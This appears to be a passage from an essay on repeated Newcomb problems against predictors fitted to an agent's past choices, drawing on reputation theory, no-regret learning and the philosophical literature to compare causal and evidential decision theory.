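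The test shows what the choice affects, but not whether the agent has a reason to care about those effects. If an agent playing the copy predictor met Neal's condition on motive, its choices would still determine whether its later boxes were full or empty, but it would have no reason to consider them. At γ = 0, CDT recommends two-boxing in every round, so the agent finds an empty box every day after the first.

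### An investment in a reputation

Economists know this trade-off as the problem of a seller who can save money on today's order but lose future business by doing so. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2024) models a seller of customized goods in an online marketplace. For each order, the seller either makes the goods to the buyer's specification, at extra cost, or sends standard ones. The buyer either keeps the whole order or returns part of it.

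In the basic version of the model, the buyer decides without knowing what the seller has done this time. The seller therefore earns more on any single order by sending standard goods, whatever the buyer does, just as two-boxing pays more whatever is in the box. But later buyers can see how often the seller customized recent orders, as eBay shoppers can see counts of good and bad reviews. Pei proves that a patient seller is guaranteed close to what a seller known to customize every order would earn. This holds even if buyers see only the most recent order, and the copy predictor likewise uses only one past choice.

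Pei's theorem does not apply directly to Newcomb's payoffs, because it assumes that customizing costs the seller less when the buyer keeps the order than when the buyer returns part of it, whereas one-boxing costs K whether the box is full or empty. Pei's buyers also have to infer from a good record what the seller will do with the next order, and they begin by thinking the seller may be of a type that always customizes. Much of the proof shows that it is never worthwhile for a seller to exploit a good reputation and rebuild it later, as the alternator does with its box. The theorem isn't needed for the copy predictor, which repeats the agent's last choice without reasoning about the agent's motives, so the agent can build a perfect reputation in one round, for $1,000.

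A much stranger explanation of one-boxing in the original puzzle is that the choice influences a prediction made earlier. Neal mentions a 1998 argument by Schmidt that a Newcomb problem with a highly accurate predictor is best viewed as involving this kind of backward causation. When the problem is repeated, one-boxing pays without backward causation, because Monday's choice comes before Tuesday's prediction and can influence it.

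It also doesn't depend on a correlation between copies of the agent. The copy predictor copies only a choice and contains no copy of the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which each of two players gets a million if the other takes one box. If the other player is an exact replica of you, one argument for taking one box is that your replica will then do the same. The counterargument is that your action has no effect on your replica's, so you should take both. Against the copy predictor, the player who gets the million is the agent itself in the next round, and today's choice does affect what that player receives, even if the programmer replaces the agent's policy overnight.

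The same encyclopedia entry discusses treating the successive stages of one person's life as the players. In its example, a patient wears a device that sends electric current through their body. Every day for ten years, the patient can turn it up by one setting and collect $1,000. No single increase is noticeable, but by the end the pain is so great that a rational person would give up all their wealth to go back. A constant two-boxer also collects $1,000 a day at the expense of its later self. The patient's choice is difficult because no single increase seems to do any harm, whereas each decision to take both boxes against the copy predictor costs the agent exactly $1,000,000 in the next round. The choice is therefore easy for an agent that gives its later rewards any substantial weight.

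## How the predictor's learning rule changes the best choice

The copy predictor uses only the last choice, so one-boxing brings its whole benefit in the next round. Most predictors fitted to data use more of the record. One-boxing costs K in the current round, but the benefit may arrive slowly, shrink as the record grows, or depend on how evenly the record is split between one-boxing and two-boxing. Against some of these predictors, constant one-boxing is not the best policy, even for a very patient agent.

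### Exponential averaging

Exponential averaging is a common way to track a quantity that may change. The predictor stores one number between 0 and 1, its forecast probability of one-boxing, and mixes in each new choice:

new forecast = (1 − η) × old forecast + η × newest choice

The newest choice counts as 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, and η is the refit weight. The program fills the box with probability equal to the forecast. At η = 1, the program is the copy predictor. At η = 0.1, taking one box today instead of two raises the chance of a full box by 10 percentage points tomorrow, 9 the day after, 8.1 the day after that, and so on.

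The discounted benefit of one-boxing once is therefore

γηM + γ²η(1 − η)M + γ³η(1 − η)²M + … = γηM / (1 − γ(1 − η)).

One-boxing pays when this exceeds K. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives γηM > K(1 − γ) + γηK, and collecting the terms in η gives

η > K(1 − γ) / (γ(M − K)).

| M/K | γ | Refit weight above which one-boxing pays | Average delay of the benefit at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
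| 1,000 | 0.99 | about 0.00001 | about 99,000 rounds |
| 10 | 0.9 | about 0.012 | 81 rounds |
| 2 | 0.9 | about 0.11 | 9 rounds |

The first threshold is tiny because a low refit weight delays the benefit of one-boxing without reducing it. The percentage points in the example (10, 9, 8.1 and so on) add up to 100, as they would at any refit weight. In an indefinite game, each one-boxing choice therefore adds one full box on average, after an average wait of 1/η rounds. That wait matters little to an agent that barely discounts the future.

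The wait matters more when the prize is small. With M/K = 2, as in the environment that Krueger and colleagues built, a refit weight of 0.1 raises the threshold for γ from 0.5 to about 0.91.

As with the copy predictor, the best policy over an indefinite run is constant, whatever the current forecast.

### A plain average over the whole record

A simpler program uses the share of one-boxing in the whole record as its forecast, so that every choice has the same weight. After t rounds that weight is 1/t, and it keeps falling as the record grows. One-boxing in round t adds M/t to the expected reward of the next round, M/(t + 1) to the one after, and so on. With discounting, the total is at most

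γM / ((1 − γ)t),

and it is close to this once the record is much longer than the stretch of future the agent cares about. Setting it equal to K shows that the agent should switch to two-boxing after roughly

γM / ((1 − γ)K)

rounds. With the standard sums and γ = 0.99, that is about 99,000 rounds. For M/K = 10 and γ = 0.9 the formula gives 90, and an exact calculation puts the first two-boxing round at 82.

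After the agent switches to two-boxing, its past one-boxing still keeps its box full some of the time. In round 198,000, when it has two-boxed as often as it has one-boxed, the box is full half the time. By round 1,000,000 the box is full only one time in ten, but returning to one-boxing would lose money. Each choice then has a weight of one in a million, so one-boxing once has a discounted benefit of about $99 and costs $1,000.

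Without discounting, the best choice depends on how long the game lasts. If there are T rounds, one-boxing in round t adds about M × ln(T/t) to later rewards, so the agent should keep one-boxing until round T × e^(−K/M). With the standard sums, it takes both boxes only in the last 0.1% of rounds. This share rises to 9.5% when M/K = 10 and to 39% when M/K = 2. When M/K = 2, the agent averages about 1.11 × M a round, which is more than a constant one-boxer earns.

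Economists have found a similar decline in models of reputation. Wolitzky's *Lecture 9* (2024), from an MIT course, describes a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson about a long-lived player whose opponents see its actions only through noisy signals. After a long good record, the opponents still expect good behavior whatever the latest signal is, so the player can gain by deviating occasionally. It does so infinitely often, and its reputation eventually disappears.

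A programmer can prevent the decline by having the predictor average only the latest n choices. Each choice then has weight 1/n for n rounds, however long the game has lasted. With the standard sums and γ = 0.99, one-boxing is the better choice at every stage as long as n is below about 99,000.

### Majority rule

The programs above fill the box at random, with a probability equal to the forecast. A programmer who wants a definite prediction might instead have the program predict whichever choice is more common in the record. This majority rule is usually more accurate, but the agent can exploit it. Against an agent that one-boxes at random 80% of the time, the majority rule is right in 80% of rounds, while a program that predicts one-boxing at random with probability 0.8 is right in only 68%.

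Suppose the agent takes one box in the first two rounds and then alternates, starting with two boxes. One-boxing is always at least one choice ahead in the record, so from round 2 onwards the box is always full. The agent collects M + K and M in turn, for an average of

M + K/2,

or $1,000,500. The predictor forecasts one-boxing every time, and its accuracy falls to about one half. With the standard sums the agent gains only 0.05% over constant one-boxing, but with M/K = 2 it gains 25%.

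No policy has a higher long-run average payoff. If the agent two-boxes in more than half of all rounds, two-boxing becomes the more common choice in the record and the predictor starts leaving boxes empty. Each two-boxing choice beyond half gains the agent K but loses it two full boxes.

Under majority rule, the effect of a single choice also depends on the record. Taking both boxes today changes no forecast for a long time if one-boxing is 50,000 choices ahead, but it empties tomorrow's box if one-boxing is only one choice ahead. A patient follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes while the lead is large and one box when it is about to disappear.

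### Predictors that learn patterns

Alternating works less well against a slightly better predictor. This predictor keeps two tallies, one of what the agent did after one-boxing and the other of what it did after two-boxing, and forecasts the more common choice in the tally that matches the agent's last choice. It soon learns the alternating pattern, and from then on it is always right. The agent then gets M when it takes one box and only K when it takes both, so its average drops to (M + K)/2, or $500,500, just over half of what a constant one-boxer earns.

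The agent can respond with a longer pattern: one box, one box, both, both. After either choice, its next choice is one box half the time. Given a small head start in both tallies, the agent again finds every box full. The programmer can make this pattern fully predictable too by adding tallies for each combination of the last two choices, but the agent can then switch to an even longer pattern.

Learning patterns protects the predictor only against agents that behave regularly, so an agent can still exploit it by choosing at random. If the agent one-boxes with probability 0.51 in every round, independently of earlier rounds, then one-boxing is the more likely choice after any history. A predictor that has learned this fills the opaque box every time, and the agent's average payoff approaches M + 0.49K, where M is the amount in the opaque box when filled and K is the amount in the transparent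 box.

A programmer can limit what a randomising agent gains in at least two ways. One is to go back to filling the box with a probability equal to the forecast, so that an agent that one-boxes 51% of the time finds a full box only 51% of the time. This makes the predictor slightly less accurate but removes the reward for one-boxing barely more than half the time. The other is to predict the majority choice from a short record. If only the last three choices count, the agent must one-box at least twice in any three rounds to keep every box full, which limits its average to M + K/3. The limit is M + 2K/5 if the last five choices count, and M if only the last one does, since that is the copy predictor.

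### What a patient player can secure by reputation

Game theorists have proved more general results about players whose opponents learn from their past actions. Many of these results use the Stackelberg payoff, which is what a player would get by publicly committing to an action before the opponent responds. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is the best single action to commit to. A predictor that maximizes its accuracy would respond by filling the box, so the Stackelberg payoff is M.

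Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied one long-lived player who faces a sequence of opponents. Each opponent plays once, moves at the same time as the long-lived player, and has seen all previous play. The opponents assign some positive probability, however small, to the player being a type that always takes the Stackelberg action. Under these assumptions, the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that are best replies to one another) exceeds a bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the discount factor approaches 1.

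Wolitzky gives a short proof, illustrated here with Newcomb's boxes. Suppose the predictor starts with a 1% probability that the agent is a machine that always one-boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty only when it thinks two-boxing is more likely than one-boxing. Each time the agent one-boxes and finds the box empty, Bayes' rule more than doubles the predictor's probability that the agent is the machine. Since 1% can double at most six times without exceeding 100%, an agent that always one-boxes will find at most six empty boxes, however long the game lasts. If the agent is patient enough, losing six prizes hardly reduces its overall payoff. In equilibrium, it must earn at least as much as it would by imitating the machine.

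The theorem applies to predictors that update by Bayes' rule and try to be right in the current round. It doesn't cover a simple averaging program, for which the agent needs the calculations above, or an opponent with long-term plans of its own. Wolitzky explains that a patient opponent might not respond for fear that the player will punish it once it does, and good behavior may never remove that suspicion.

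Nor does a guaranteed payoff determine what the agent does. Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Reputation Games*, kept almost the same setting and calculated how rarely a very patient player might take the Stackelberg action in equilibrium. With Newcomb's payoffs, their formula gives a minimum frequency of one-boxing of

(M − K) / (2M − K).

This minimum is just under 50% with the standard sums, 47% with M/K = 10, and 33% with M/K = 2. The agent can one-box half the time while the boxes are full, which earns it an average of M + K/2 per round. It can then two-box with an empty box for some rounds before its average falls to M. Li and Pei show that any frequency between the minimum and 100% is possible if everyone also sees a shared random signal. Reputation gives a patient agent a reason to one-box often, but not necessarily always.

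A 1992 extension by Fudenberg and Levine, which Wolitzky also covers, allows types that are committed to randomising between the two choices. If the predictor gives positive probability to a type that one-boxes 51% of the time, a patient agent can secure nearly M + 0.49K by imitating that type. This is the same payoff the randomising agent earned against the pattern-learning program.

### Limited records and cycles of trust

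In Liu and Skrzypacz's *Limited Records and Reputation*, opponents see only the long-lived player's last few actions. As Wolitzky summarises the model, each opponent decides how much to trust the player, and the player decides how much to exploit that trust. Exploitation gains the player more when the opponent trusts more. In equilibrium, trust grows gradually after each betrayal. Once the last betrayal has dropped out of the visible record, the player exploits again, and the cycle repeats throughout the game.

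Pei's online seller is less tempted to cheat when buyers trust it, and it never finds such a cycle worthwhile. Newcomb's problem falls exactly between the two models, because the gain from two-boxing is K whatever the predictor expects.

So neither model settles whether a cycle is best against a history-fitted predictor, because that depends on the program. An agent gains nothing by cycling against the copy predictor, but against a predictor that uses the majority of the last three choices, it does best by repeating one box, one box, both. The opponents in Liu and Skrzypacz's model would anticipate the third choice, but this program only counts past choices, so the box is full even in the round when the agent takes both.

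### Playing against a no-regret predictor

Computer scientists have studied the same situation without assuming that the opponent uses Bayes' rule. They call the strategic player the optimizer and its opponent the learner. The learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the same sequence of moves. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero. If a no-regret predictor earns a point for each correct forecast, then in the long run it is right at least as often as if it had always predicted the choice the agent made most often.

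In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) define the Stackelberg value as the most an optimizer can get by committing to a random mixture of actions, when the learner responds optimally and breaks ties in the optimizer's favor. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would commit to one-boxing exactly half the time, so the value is M + K/2. They prove that an optimizer can get an average arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner if future rewards are not discounted and the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some alternative matches or beats whatever the optimizer does. Newcomb's predictor has no such action, since filling the box is right for one-boxers and leaving it empty is right for two-boxers.

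They also prove that if the learner has only two actions, the optimizer cannot get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. This limit applies here because the predictor has only two actions, filling the box or leaving it empty. Together, the theorems imply that the best long-run average against any no-regret predictor is M + K/2. A more sophisticated pattern learner can't lower this average without giving up its no-regret guarantee.

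Majority rule is not a no-regret method. If it fills the box on a tie, an agent can take both boxes whenever the record is tied and one box whenever two-boxing is ahead. The predictor is then wrong in every round, while a constant forecast would be right in half of them. The agent gains nothing by this, since it averages only (M + K)/2. The limit of M + K/2 against majority rule comes from the counting argument above, not from the theorem. Filling the box with a probability equal to the forecast is not a no-regret method either. It is right less often than a constant forecast against an agent that chooses at random but favors one-boxing, though this failure makes it harder to exploit.

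If the learner has three actions, the ceiling may not hold. Deng and colleagues consider mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is much lower than another's. They construct a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the optimizer averages 1 per round by playing one action for the first half of the game and another for the second. The learner's best reply to the second action did badly in the first half, so its total is still too low for the learner to choose it. The learner moves instead to a third action, which benefits the optimizer. It is responding to the average of two very different periods, much as the plain-average predictor does after round 99,000. If a programmer let Newcomb's predictor put in half the prize when unsure, the predictor would have three actions and the two-action theorem would no longer apply, though that alone wouldn't guarantee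 the agent a higher payoff.

The ceiling applies again if the learner meets a stricter standard, no swap regret. This means that for each action the learner took, no single replacement would have done appreciably better across the rounds in which it took that action. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) treats the Stackelberg strategy as the best response to such learners, and gives the optimizer advice about which algorithm it is facing.

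A good strategy can also be hard to find. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) presents games in which an optimizer needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions to discover the best commitment against a mean-based learner. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) assume that the optimizer knows all the payoffs and the learner's update rule. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always plan moves whose average payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best possible. This holds for a broad class of deterministic mean-based learners, even if the optimizer can randomise.

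The number of actions in their hard games grows with the number of rounds. The result is therefore no obstacle in Newcomb's problem, where each side has two actions and the best long-run average is already known. It becomes relevant if the programmer adds many boxes or many possible forecasts.

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies how a learner's step size, which resembles the refit weight, affects its losses in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A learner with a small step size loses while it slowly abandons bad actions, and an opponent can easily lead a learner with a large step size back and forth. The total loss grows most slowly when the step size is about 1/√T for a game of T rounds, and the loss per round then shrinks to zero as T grows. Newcomb's problem is not zero-sum, because a correct forecast of one-boxing is good for both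 sides. Tuning the refit weight in the same way would not remove the agent's reason to one-box, since each one-boxing choice still leads to a full box later.

### When two-boxing is best in every round

All the thresholds above assume that the agent puts some weight on later rounds. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Abram Demski raised the case where encounters with the predictor are so far apart that the immediate gain from two-boxing outweighs the discounted benefit of a full box next time. Vanessa Kosoy answered that the agent should then take both boxes, because it prefers a gain now to a larger one later.

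For example, suppose the agent meets the copy predictor once a century and discounts the future by 8% a year. A million dollars a century from now is worth about $455 today, less than the $1,000 in the transparent box. If the opaque box is full at the first meeting, always one-boxing has a present value of about $1,000,455 and always two-boxing about $1,001,000. The same comparison applies at every later meeting, even though an agent that always two-boxes finds the opaque box empty after the first. Kosoy concluded that two-boxing is correct in every round, since an agent that one-boxed in any round would do worse.

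Demski at first objected that such an agent would like to be known as a one-boxer and would commit to one-boxing next time if it could. He compared this to hyperbolic discounting, in which people's plans change just because time passes. Kosoy agreed that the agent would make a commitment if the predictor could see it. The agent could then take both boxes today and still find the opaque box full next time.

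However, the comparison with hyperbolic discounting doesn't fit an agent with a constant discount factor. Without a visible commitment, the agent judges the next meeting's choice the same way today as it will then, and prefers two boxes both times. If it visibly commits to one-boxing, the predictor responds before the next meeting, so the agent gives up $1,000 and receives $1,000,000 at the same meeting instead of waiting another century for the prize. That trade is worthwhile at any discount factor.

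Demski then accepted that two-boxing makes sense with steep discounting if the predictor's first guess is fixed or random and it learns only from later choices. He still objected that if the predictor has the agent's source code and can follow the early part of its deliberation, an agent that settles on one-boxing early enough could influence even the first forecast. That influence makes this a different kind of predictor, which Neal's condition on timing excludes from the original puzzle.

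Demski also worried about a predictable last encounter. In the final round, the agent has no future rewards to gain by one-boxing. If the predictor foresees this, the agent also has less reason to one-box in the round before, and so on back through the game. Wolitzky describes the best-known example of this, the chain store paradox. A shop could deter competitors by fighting the first few, but if everyone reasons backwards from the last competitor, the shop never fights and all the competitors enter.

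A history-fitted predictor that only averages past choices does not adjust for the end of the game, so taking both boxes in the final round does not make it best to do so in every earlier round. Against the copy predictor, with the standard sums and no discounting, the agent should take both boxes only in the final round. With exponential averaging, M/K = 10 and η = 0.01, it should do so in the last 11 rounds, because too few rounds remain to recover the money it would give up by taking only one box.

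## Does the repeated game still divide causal and evidential decision theory?

An agent that follows CDT against the copy predictor takes one box until the final round and then takes both. EDT recommends one box in a single-round game, but in the final round of a longer game it does so only if the agent has lost track of its past choices. If the agent remembers them, the two theories agree in every round.

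Philosophers were writing about repeated play by the 1970s. Several of them recommend one box for it, though for different reasons.

### Repeated play and the judge of character

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, sorts the possible explanations of the predictor's success by whether the player's choice could affect the money. In one of them, the same player faces the predictor many times, and the predictor judges the player's character from earlier rounds. The player's choices then help determine later predictions, and one-boxing is plainly reasonable. CDT and EDT both recommend it here, because taking both boxes causes the loss of later prizes.

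Mackie also imagines a seer whom the player could fool. The ideal player would appear to have reformed at the start of every game, then take both boxes again. With Mackie's amounts, this would earn $11,000 a round. A program that reads only past choices is hard to fool this way, because the player can look like a one-boxer only by taking one box. Majority rule still lets the player take both boxes and win the prize in half of all rounds, for an average of $10,500. Against the copy predictor, a player who takes both boxes always loses the next round's prize.

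Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, thinks cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is attractive because the two players, acting together, have the power to bring about an outcome they would both agree to. She suggests that one-boxing may appeal to people because they assume they share a similar power with the predictor, rather than because they reason evidentially. She finds this assumption natural but unwarranted.

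In repeated play, whether a player's choices can affect what later boxes contain depends on what the predictor reads. If it reads only the player's genome before each round, a thousand rounds are a thousand separate Newcomb problems, and CDT recommends taking both boxes in every one. If it reads the player's past choices instead, the player can causally influence the later boxes, and needs no partner to do so.

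Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, passes over this difference. He argues that when nobody knows how many rounds there will be, and the predictor is a little better than chance, a player who always leaves the thousand does better on average than one who always takes it. This is also true with the genome-reading seer, but there a defender of CDT would accept it and still take both boxes, as in the single-choice problem, because the player's choices did not put the extra money there.

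Woodward does usefully point out that, in Nozick's original story, the player knows that the being has often predicted the player's own choices and, as far as the player knows, has never been wrong. The single choice is therefore the last of a series. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, also finds Nozick's set-up ambiguous between one round and many. He thinks this ambiguity makes both answers seem plausible, since people who picture a single encounter take both boxes and people who picture a repeated one take only the opaque box.

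The last choice in a series can't improve any later rounds, so the history in Nozick's story gives the player evidence of the predictor's skill but no motive to build a reputation.

### Is the predictor a second prisoner?

Schmidt-Petri recommends taking two boxes if the problem occurs once and one box if it repeats indefinitely. He reaches this conclusion through an argument by the philosopher David Lewis.

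Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, describes two prisoners who can each take a thousand dollars or leave it. Each gets a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. From one prisoner's side, the situation has three features:

1. A thousand dollars is there for the taking.
2. A million may arrive as well, but nothing the prisoner does now has any effect on that.
3. The million arrives if and only if the other prisoner declines the thousand.

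Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions, but in the third the million depends on a prediction that the player will decline the thousand. Lewis argues that this difference is superficial. Nobody needs to form a prediction, so long as the million depends on some process that could support one. That process could be a replica of the player, even a poor one, since causal and evidential decision theory already conflict when the average reliability exceeds ½ + K/(2M). Another person in the same predicament is a poor replica. Lewis concludes that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, and he would take the thousand in both.

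He adds that the prediction could come at the same time as the choice, or even later, provided the choice has no effect on it. The second feature is therefore the essential one, and it fails when the game is repeated with a predictor fitted to the agent's past choices, because Monday's choice affects Tuesday's million, though not Monday's. Lewis's identification therefore covers each round on its own but not the sequence.

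Schmidt-Petri extends it to the sequence by borrowing results about repeated prisoner's dilemmas. There are two difficulties with this, apart from the broken condition.

The first is that the borrowed results are weaker than his recommendation. Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* surveys ten approaches to the repeated dilemma, including the "folk theorems" of game theory. These show that an infinitely repeated dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, which vary in how much the players cooperate and include constant defection. The theorems therefore permit cooperation without requiring it, and what a player should do still depends on what the other player is expected to do. One-boxing against the copy predictor has firmer support because the program follows a fixed rule and the agent can calculate the best reply to it.

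Spohn also doubts that indefinite repetition fairly describes anybody's life. Theorists often read the discount factor as the chance of another round, but he replies that we are all sure to play at most, say, a million times. If so, the game is finite, and the second difficulty arises.

### How cooperation unravels between two reasoners

The backward reasoning of the chain store paradox also leads both players to defect from the start in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Spohn describes the same result by starting from the first round. One player cooperates in the hope of making the other more likely to cooperate in the next round. But the other will cooperate then only if they hope to influence the first player in the round after that. Each hope depends on a similar hope about the next round, up to the last round, where both players already know it will fail.

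Roy Sorensen discussed repeated versions of both problems in 1985, including games whose length the players know. Spohn takes the name and wording of the "mirror principle" from him. Under this principle, two rational agents with the same evidence and preferences will make the same choice, unless they choose at random. Lawrence Davis had used this idea in 1977 to defend cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. He argued that each prisoner is sure the other will do the same, so both should prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

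Spohn accepts the principle but thinks it leaves out how a rational agent gets from evidence and preferences to a choice. If both prisoners choose by standard game theory, each will expect to defect, and they will indeed do the same thing.

Schmidt-Petri relies on a similar symmetry. He argues that the two players of a prisoner's dilemma will behave alike, whether they play once or repeatedly, if each wants to maximize their payoff. Accurate prediction is then unsurprising and doesn't require a supernatural predictor. But this explains the accuracy of a predictor that has a prisoner's payoffs and reasons from them. The copy predictor has no preferences or theory of rational choice, and it predicts a steady agent accurately because the agent keeps making the same choice.

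Woodward rejects the analogy between the two repeated problems on similar grounds. A prisoner ranks the outcomes by self-interest, whereas the most that one can infer about Newcomb's predictor is that it prefers the player to get something, but not everything. It is indifferent between a player who leaves with a million and one who leaves with a thousand. (This is just how a predictor would rank the outcomes if it cared only about being right.)

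The missing payoffs are not enough to prevent the unraveling, however. Suppose a predictor earns one point for each correct forecast and works out what a payoff-maximizing agent would do. In a ten-round game, it predicts two-boxing in round 10, whatever the agent did in round 9, and leaves that box empty. The agent then gains nothing by one-boxing in round 9, so the predictor forecasts two-boxing there as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so all ten boxes are empty and the agent earns $1,000 a round, or $10,000 in total. The unraveling depends on a predictor that reasons about the agent's incentives, which a program that looks up the last choice does not do.

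### Ten rounds against the copy predictor

If the agent and the programmer both know that the game will last ten rounds, with the standard sums, no discounting, and a full box in round 1, working backward from the last round gives the agent's best plan.

In round 10 there is no later box to fill, so taking both boxes earns an extra $1,000. In round 9, one-boxing costs $1,000 but puts $1,000,000 in the round 10 box. The agent collects that million even if it takes both boxes in round 10, so one-boxing in round 9 brings a net gain of $999,000. The same calculation applies in rounds 1 to 8.

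The table shows what happens if the agent starts with one box and switches to both for the rest of the game.

| First round of two-boxing | Full boxes found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | $10,000,000 |
| Round 10 | 10 | $10,001,000 |
| Round 9 | 9 | $9,002,000 |
| Round 5 | 5 | $5,006,000 |
| Round 1 | 1 | $1,010,000 |

An agent that knows which round is last takes both boxes only in that round, which adds $1,000. It would lose $999,000 for each round earlier that it switched to taking both boxes, so it has no reason to switch sooner.

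In terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copy predictor plays tit-for-tat, the strategy of repeating the other player's last move. Spohn mentions it as the most successful strategy in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. A human tit-for-tat player who knew which round was the last would be tempted to defect in it. This doesn't apply to the program, which gains nothing by leaving a box empty.

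Of Spohn's ten approaches, the closest to this game is Teddy Seidenfeld's suggestion to make the continuation of a dilemma depend on past cooperation. Spohn agrees that cooperation is then rational by ordinary decision theory and that the backward argument loses its force. He regards this as a partial solution, since it changes the game. In Newcomb's problem, using a predictor that computes its forecasts from the agent's record makes this change, because later prizes then depend on past one-boxing.

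Cooperation doesn't unravel even if the predictor is trained on many ten-round games and given the round number as an input, because its forecasts still depend on what the agent did. Such a predictor could learn that the agent always takes both boxes in round 10. Suppose it forecasts each round by copying the agent's choice in the same round of the previous game. If there are five games, taking one box in round 10 of the first leads the predictor to fill the box in round 10 of the second. A patient agent should therefore take one box in every round of the first four games and both boxes in every round of the fifth, when its choices no longer affect any forecast.

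### Spohn's trap

Spohn wanted to show that one-boxing can be rational in a repeated Newcomb problem even where the backward argument holds. He noticed that before round 5, say, an agent can regard its choice in that round and the prediction for it as correlated, but once the round arrives, the agent must treat the prediction as independent of the choice. Spohn calls this change a trap that anyone falls into merely by moving through time.

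Spohn proposed that the agent escape the trap by changing its preferences. An agent that understands the trap should add enough value to one-boxing in later rounds to match what it seemed to be worth from the earlier point of view. Spohn thought insight alone should produce this change, much as an outside authority can end a prisoner's dilemma by punishing defection. He admitted that the solution might look "cheap or miraculous".

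With the copy predictor, a plan made before round 1 and a series of choices made one at a time lead to the same ten actions, because each one-boxing choice before the last round is worth the money it gives up, even when judged at the time of that choice. With the policy-reading predictor, the plan and the separate choices conflict. An agent that could fix its policy in advance would choose one-boxing, but in every round it gains by taking both boxes.

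Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, withdrew the argument about repetition because he no longer saw how to work it out. He also gave up two-boxing, which he had defended since 1978, because he had decided that theorists needed to rethink the single choice. His new argument starts from the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, which he calls the decision situation. The decision situation causes the action and may also cause the prediction. If it causes both, the action appears to cause the prediction in a simplified model that leaves the decision situation out, and CDT applied to that model recommends one box. *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, a later paper by Spohn, returns to this view and argues that causal decision theorists should one-box.

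This later argument works only if the prediction comes from the same state of mind as the choice. In round 10 of the game above, the prediction comes from the choice in round 9. If the agent thinks afresh in round 10, the state of mind it reaches did not affect what was put in the box.

### An agent that knows its record

EDT's advice in the ten-round game depends on what the current choice tells the agent about the current box. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, provide a precise way to put this. They let s stand for a hidden state, such as the contents of the opaque box, which the action a does not affect. CDT weighs the outcomes by P(s), the agent's probability for the state before it considers the action. EDT weighs them by P(s | a), the probability given the action. Everything else in the two calculations is the same,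 so the theories can conflict over one round only if

P(s | a) ≠ P(s).

In their version for many rounds, all agents treat their past actions as evidence about the hidden state, including those that follow CDT. EDT extends this to the action now under consideration. (One form of sequential EDT goes further and also counts the agent's planned future actions as evidence.)

Against the copy predictor, the last choice settles the matter completely. An agent that took one box in round 9 knows that the round 10 box is full, and considering one action or the other cannot make it any more or less full. The EDT calculation for round 10 is then:

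- one-boxing: 1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000
- two-boxing: 1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,001,000

If the agent took both boxes in round 9, the sums are $0 and $1,000. EDT recommends both boxes either way, as CDT does.

In the earlier rounds, both theories recommend taking one box. Today's choice has no bearing on today's box, and its effect on tomorrow's box is causal, so both count it. If the agent is unsure what it will do later, EDT could also count today's one-boxing as a sign of more one-boxing to come. In the ten-round game, this doesn't change EDT's recommendation in round 9, because also taking one box in round 10 would lose the agent at most $1,000, while one-boxing in round 9 gains it $999,000. In an indefinite game, a sign of further one-boxing is good news exactly when one-boxing is worthwhile, so it strengthens the case for what CDT already recommends.

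Round 1 is an exception if the programmer, who has no record of past choices to use, sets the first forecast by studying the agent. The agent then faces a standard Newcomb problem in that round. A first forecast that is fixed in advance or decided by a coin toss doesn't depend on the agent.

The theories can agree even when the agent doesn't know what is in the box. Suppose the program averages the agent's past choices and fills the box with a probability of 0.7. The agent can calculate this probability from its record, but its choice is no evidence of whether the box was filled. Both theories therefore value one-boxing in the last round at $700,000 and two-boxing at $701,000.

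The agent doesn't need to know the exact rule either. Suppose it took one box eight times and then both boxes once, and thinks the programmer is equally likely to have installed the copy predictor or majority rule. The next box is empty under the copy predictor and full under majority rule. If the agent's choice is no evidence about which program is running, both theories again put the chance of a full box at one half. They agree because the predictor uses nothing about the agent except the record, which the agent also has.

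An agent with a known record therefore falls outside the classic problem, because it does not meet Neal's condition on what participants know. Neal cites a similar statement by Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, that people facing the problem have no evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from everyone else who faces it. A list of the agent's own past choices is such evidence when the predictor works from the same list.

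It also affects Nozick's story, in which the player has seen the being predict their choices many times. If the being bases its prediction only on those earlier choices and the player remembers them, EDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT disagrees with causal decision theory in this story only if the player believes that the being knows something else about them.

A slight suspicion of this sort is enough. Let w be the chance that, in the last round, the program ignores the record and uses a perfect forecast based on something hidden from the agent, such as its source code. With a record that would otherwise guarantee a full box, one-boxing is worth M and two-boxing is worth (1 − w)M + K. EDT therefore recommends one box when

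w > K/M.

The same condition applies if the record points to an empty box. With the standard sums, the theories disagree again when the suspicion exceeds 0.1%, since CDT still recommends taking both boxes. The threshold rises to 10% with Mackie's smaller prize, and to 50% with a prize twice the guaranteed sum.

### An agent that has forgotten its record

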